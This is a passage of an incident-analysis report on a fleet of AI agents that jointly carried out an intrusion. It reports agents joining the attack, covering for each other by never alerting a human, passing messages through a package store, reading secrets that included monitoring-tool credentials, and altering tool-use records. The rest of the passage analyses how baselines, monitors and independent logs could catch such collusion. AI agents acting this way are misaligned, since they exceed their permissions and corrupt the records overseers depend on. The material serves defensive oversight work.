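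Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. A company therefore can't rely on its agents to report each other.

The investigation also shows the risk of preserving only the records that triggered an alarm. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion, and later a broader set of 1,196. The investigators revised and expanded their conclusions as they received more data. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

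The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it. A company that uses a model to investigate copies of itself should have people check a sample of the conclusions against the original records.

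### What a comparison between agents could have shown

Neither investigation tested whether comparing agents with one another would have revealed the attack. The following analysis is this report's own, based on their published figures.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. The last row uses an assumed fleet size of 20,000, because METR gives the total only as tens of thousands.

| Comparison group | Share that joined the attack |
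|---|---|
| The 533 agents active on the board during the attack | Over 90% |
| All 1,200 or so agents that used the board | About 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 3.5% |

The attack would have looked normal against a baseline learned from the 533 active agents, as happens whenever most of a group misbehaves. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and that agent would have looked anomalous against the same baseline.

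A small enough share of the whole fleet joined the attack that a median would have described the other agents well. But if the company had used the same data to set an alarm threshold that flagged the highest 0.1% of scores, it would have flagged only 20 of the 20,000 agents. Even if all 20 were attackers, the detector would have missed 680 others. The investigators would have had to find those by searching for what the 20 had in common.

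Agents were supposed to install software from the package store, not write to it, so the number of entries each agent wrote there would have been a promising measurement. If most agents wrote nothing, however, the median and the MAD would both be zero and the robust z-score would be undefined. A rule that flagged any unexpected write would work better.

Such a rule could have given an early warning. About two days before the first intrusion into Hugging Face, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. But the company would have needed to know which agent made each entry, and until early July many agents shared one set of credentials for the store.

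Comparing agents with the same task would have been fairer in one respect, since an agent with an impossible task may try more approaches for legitimate reasons. But the board's users were concentrated in impossible tasks, so the comparison group would also have contained more misbehaving agents. Using both comparisons would have been safer.

A baseline from the fleet's recent past might also have been contaminated, because the main model behind the attack had trained while agents were already using the store to communicate. OpenAI's report shows that in one of the training runs that contributed to this model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while its severity rose sharply, so a monitor that only counted such messages would have missed the change.

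### Checking the trace against other records

The two reports differ on whether the agents' tampering affected the evidence. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors, but METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two statements may refer to different records, but neither report explains the difference. METR's evidence is more specific and is reason enough not to treat a trace as a complete account of what an agent did.

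An investigator should therefore check the trace against records that the agent cannot write. For the invented fleet, the checks might look like this:

| The agent's trace | Independent record | Discrepancy to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid £30 to the customer | Payments service's ledger | A different amount or account |
| Looked up 12 records | Database's own log | 92 records |
| Ran a script that reformatted a file | Network log | A large upload while the script was running |
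| Did nothing between 2 and 3 a.m. | Model gateway's log | Requests to the model during that hour |
| Had no contact with other agents | Access log of the shared file store | Notes that another agent later opened |

A discrepancy between a trace and another record doesn't prove tampering. Most of the transcripts METR examined were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the computing environments had reset. But if the payments ledger shows £430 and the trace shows £30, the investigator should treat the rest of that trace as unreliable until someone explains the difference.

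OpenAI now does some of this checking automatically. For sensitive workloads, its system compares the transcript with network records and other data before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI. Such a system should also alert someone when the other records are missing.

A record can also stop being independent during an incident. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI's report does not say that agents used them to interfere with the tool. Even so, an investigator should check which logs the agent could have reached at the time, and give more weight to copies held elsewhere. The company can prepare by continuously sending its logs to a separate system and keeping that system's credentials out of the agents' reach.

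Sampling can show how complete the traces are. The METR and Redwood investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The invented company could do the same every week with 100 payments from its ledger. If three had no matching entry in any trace, the true share of payments missing from the traces could be between about 1% and 9%, and someone should investigate those three.
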